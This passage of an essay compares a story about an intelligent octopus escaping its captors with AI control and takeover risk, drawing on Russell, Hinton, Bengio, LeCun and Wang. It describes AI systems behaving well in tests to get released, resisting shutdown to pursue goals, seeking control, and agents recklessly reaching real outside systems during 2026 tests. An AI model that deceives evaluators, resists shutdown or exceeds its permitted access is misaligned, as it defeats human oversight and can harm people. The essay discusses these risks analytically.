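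Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a similar reversal, which he called the gorilla problem, in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. According to You On AI's *Stuart Russell*, the ancestors of gorillas and humans separated about ten million years ago, humans became more intelligent, and the future of gorillas now depends on what humans choose to do. If people make something much more intelligent than themselves, they could end up in the gorillas' position. Gorillas are in trouble mostly because people want timber, minerals and farmland and are able to take them, though few people wish gorillas any harm. Russell was still using the example in December 2025, in The Diary Of CEO's podcast episode *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*.

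Russell (2022) reasons in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives people power over other species, and that people are going to build systems more intelligent than they are. People will then have to keep power, forever, over things far more powerful than themselves. By power he means the ability to achieve your objectives whatever anyone else wants or does. Keeping it forever is the hard part, because people would need to succeed every time, and in "8" they fail once.

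Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for early work on the technology behind today's AI, shares this worry. He told Zhao (2025) that a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He therefore wants developers to build AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her child. Even this example is weak, because a baby can get its mother out of bed at night but doesn't decide where the family lives.

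Some people building AI share the worry. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter and more capable than people in every field.

### Where the story fits

The crew mistakenly expects the octopus to be like other octopuses. Even after they recognize it as a dangerous animal, they leave their computers unprotected. People could make the same kind of mistake about AI, especially if they think of intelligence as a single scale on which a machine is either above or below them. Russell warns against this view, pointing out that a search engine remembers very well but can't plan, and that the reverse is true of a chess program. He concludes that there will be no single moment when AI overtakes people.

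Two events of 2026 illustrate the problem. In February Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even the most sophisticated language models couldn't match the intelligence of a cat, according to ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026). In November one such model, Anthropic's Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many considered the hardest open problem in mathematics. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof prompted Wang's warning. LeCun was thinking of abilities like common sense about the physical world, so he may still be right about the cat. Anyone in charge of such a system has to allow for its strengths as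 well as its more reassuring weaknesses.

The rival plans for the octopus also have a parallel in AI. People at the station can have good reasons for keeping the octopus alive, as Rudd does in hoping it will lead to better painkillers. The hoped-for benefits of AI are far larger. Russell estimates that if AI gave everyone on Earth a standard of living considered respectable in a developed country, world output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. He puts the present value of that gain at $13.5 quadrillion. He also says that this prospect is driving huge investments and rivalry between countries, and that the momentum appears unstoppable. Someone who wants to stop AI development is in much the same position as Frisch and Larry, who have nothing to gain from the octopus and are arguing with three people who do.

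Hinton, though, thinks rivalry affects what the AI is like, as well as making people reluctant to stop. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that, in a talk in New York that May, Hinton predicted that the race between companies to build the smartest AI would produce beings that "aren't nice" to people. In "8", competition affects only how people treat the octopus, which would have had the same aims even if Troxell and Ling's backers had never heard of it.

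The capture is probably the closest parallel. If the octopus let the crew catch it, as the twist implies, then its apparent captivity was helping it. AI researchers worry about a system that behaves well during training and testing because good behavior gets it released. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, has warned that superintelligent systems could deceive people and act to preserve themselves. He has since become more hopeful, and told Fortune (2026) that his latest research points to a technical solution. Without one, good behavior in tests would be weak evidence, because a system would have reason to behave well whether or not it meant to continue.

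Curiosity about people is just as hard to interpret. Russell wants machines to observe people closely so that the machines can learn what people prefer. The octopus also observes people closely from its tank, and for a while the crew would have had no way to distinguish its interest from the kind Russell wants.

Finally, the octopus uses human research to improve itself and then its whole species. The nearest equivalent is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. Wang doubts that humanity could stay in control of this process if nothing constrained it. The octopus has to steal what it needs, but AI companies give their systems research tools to speed up the work, so an AI with the octopus's ambitions might not need to steal anything.

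### Where it does not fit

The crew finds the octopus, whereas people build AI. This makes "8" closer to what happened to gorillas than to what AI might do to people, because gorillas didn't create humans and had no say in what humans would be like. AI developers do have a say, and Russell thinks the danger lies in how they use it. In his account, a machine could cause a catastrophe without developing goals of its own, simply by being very good at pursuing a goal that people gave it and described badly. His remedy is to build machines that remain unsure what people want, which would give the machines a reason to let people switch them off. The crew couldn't do this with the octopus because they didn't design it.

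People build AI, so they can decide not to build some kinds of it. Peele's narration gives a frightening story a good ending by suggesting that humanity's role was always to be replaced, but that is a bad way to think about a technology. Although Wang is pessimistic about control, he criticizes the AI industry's "lazy thinking" that superintelligence is inevitable and urges companies to change course.

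The octopus also has drives from evolution, while AI has no ancestors that had to find food or avoid being eaten. Hinton thinks this difference is smaller than it looks. He believes millions of years of competition between warring bands of chimps made people loyal to their own group and nasty to others, and he expects competition between companies to have a comparable effect on AI. The comparison is fairly loose. Natural selection favors whatever survives and reproduces, but companies also need customers, and few people would pay for an assistant that treated them as the octopus treats Larry. Still, customers may reward ability more reliably than good intentions, which are harder to see.

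If developers could choose an AI's drives, they would have to make it care about people in particular for Hinton's proposal to work. Real octopus mothers guard their eggs and usually die around the time the eggs hatch, so octopuses already have a version of the devotion he recommends, but it doesn't help people because it is directed at other octopuses. The octopus in "8" is also generous to other octopuses when it shares what it has learned. Hinton believes developers can still make an AI care about people, but that hardly anyone is putting much effort into it.

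Nobody trains or tests the octopus either. It arrives with its aims already formed, and the crew has little chance to learn about them before it escapes. Developers can test an AI system in many situations and change it before they release it. This gives them an advantage over the crew, though a smaller one if the system can recognize a test.

No one at the station has a plan for a captive smarter than its captors. People have at least begun to think about this problem for AI, and Russell, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all have proposals, though they disagree with one another. "8" can't show whether such proposals would work, because its characters never try one.

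Some critics of AI would reject the comparison because, they argue, an octopus is a living being and a language model is not. Lichtenberg quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who says that researchers are making "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of actual beings. Lichtenberg thinks much of the urgency disappears if Hinton is wrong about this. That seems too quick. Marcus may well be right that a language model experiences nothing, but Russell's argument requires only a highly competent machine and people who can't describe perfectly what they want.

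### Whether a smarter mind would want to take over

LeCun's objection is more serious because it applies to any superintelligent AI, and he has no doubt that one will eventually exist. At the same event in February, he argued that people expect superintelligence to lead to domination because humans are the only intelligent creatures they know. In his view, humans want to dominate because they are social animals who crave prestige, not because they are intelligent. He said machines would want to dominate only if people hardwired the desire into them, and added, "Of course, we won't do that."

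LeCun expects people to stay in charge of machines smarter than they are. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compares scientists and their future AI systems to professors and doctoral students. He says it's great to work with people smarter than you, and that "we will still be their boss". This is a reasonable answer to Hinton's claim about mothers and babies, since many professors supervise students who are cleverer than they are. But the difference in intelligence is small, and the student usually needs the professor's approval to graduate. LeCun also notes that the comparison fails in one way, because a doctoral student is supposed to become independent in the end.

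By LeCun's reasoning, an octopus would be unlikely to try to conquer people. He has cited orangutans as intelligent animals that are not very social and have no drive to dominate. Most octopuses also live alone. The episode departs from this by having others of its kind gather in the water, but even then the octopus shows no interest in prestige. It wants to live on land, where people already live.

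That is roughly the standard reply to LeCun. Almost any goal gives whoever has it a reason to gain resources and avoid being stopped, because both make success more likely. Russell's best-known example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if someone switches it off. To resist being switched off, the robot only has to want to fetch the coffee and see what would prevent it. It doesn't have to enjoy power or care about its rank. Hinton made the same point in August 2025, when he told a conference that a smart AI would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control, as Fortune (2025) reported.

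The reply shows that a machine would have such a reason, but not how strong it would be. A robot might care about coffee but care much more about doing as it is told. LeCun wants developers to build in goals that would do for AI what instincts do for animals, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. That puts him closer to Hinton than their public disagreement suggests, since both think an AI's conduct will depend on what its builders put into it. They differ mainly on how easily the builders will get it right. LeCun's assurance that nobody will hardwire a desire for domination doesn't address Russell's worry that builders could give a machine a harmless-sounding goal and get the same behavior as a side effect.

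LeCun was equally unworried by the incidents of 2026 in which AI agents broke into real computer systems. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that they were "totally preventable", that the agents had done what people asked, and that badly designed test environments were to blame. Superpowered Fancast's reviewer made much the same complaint about the researchers in "8". In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which a misconfiguration during testing had let its models reach real outside systems. It found that the models had acted recklessly but had kept to their assigned tasks and had not tried to conceal anything.

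These incidents support LeCun, in that nobody found a wish to dominate, but they also support Russell, because the models did harm while pursuing a task that people had set. The octopus, by contrast, has a purpose of its own and hides it for as long as that is useful. A version of "8" closer to these incidents would have Ling give the octopus a genetics problem, tell it that the sea outside was only part of the exercise, and leave the lid open by mistake.
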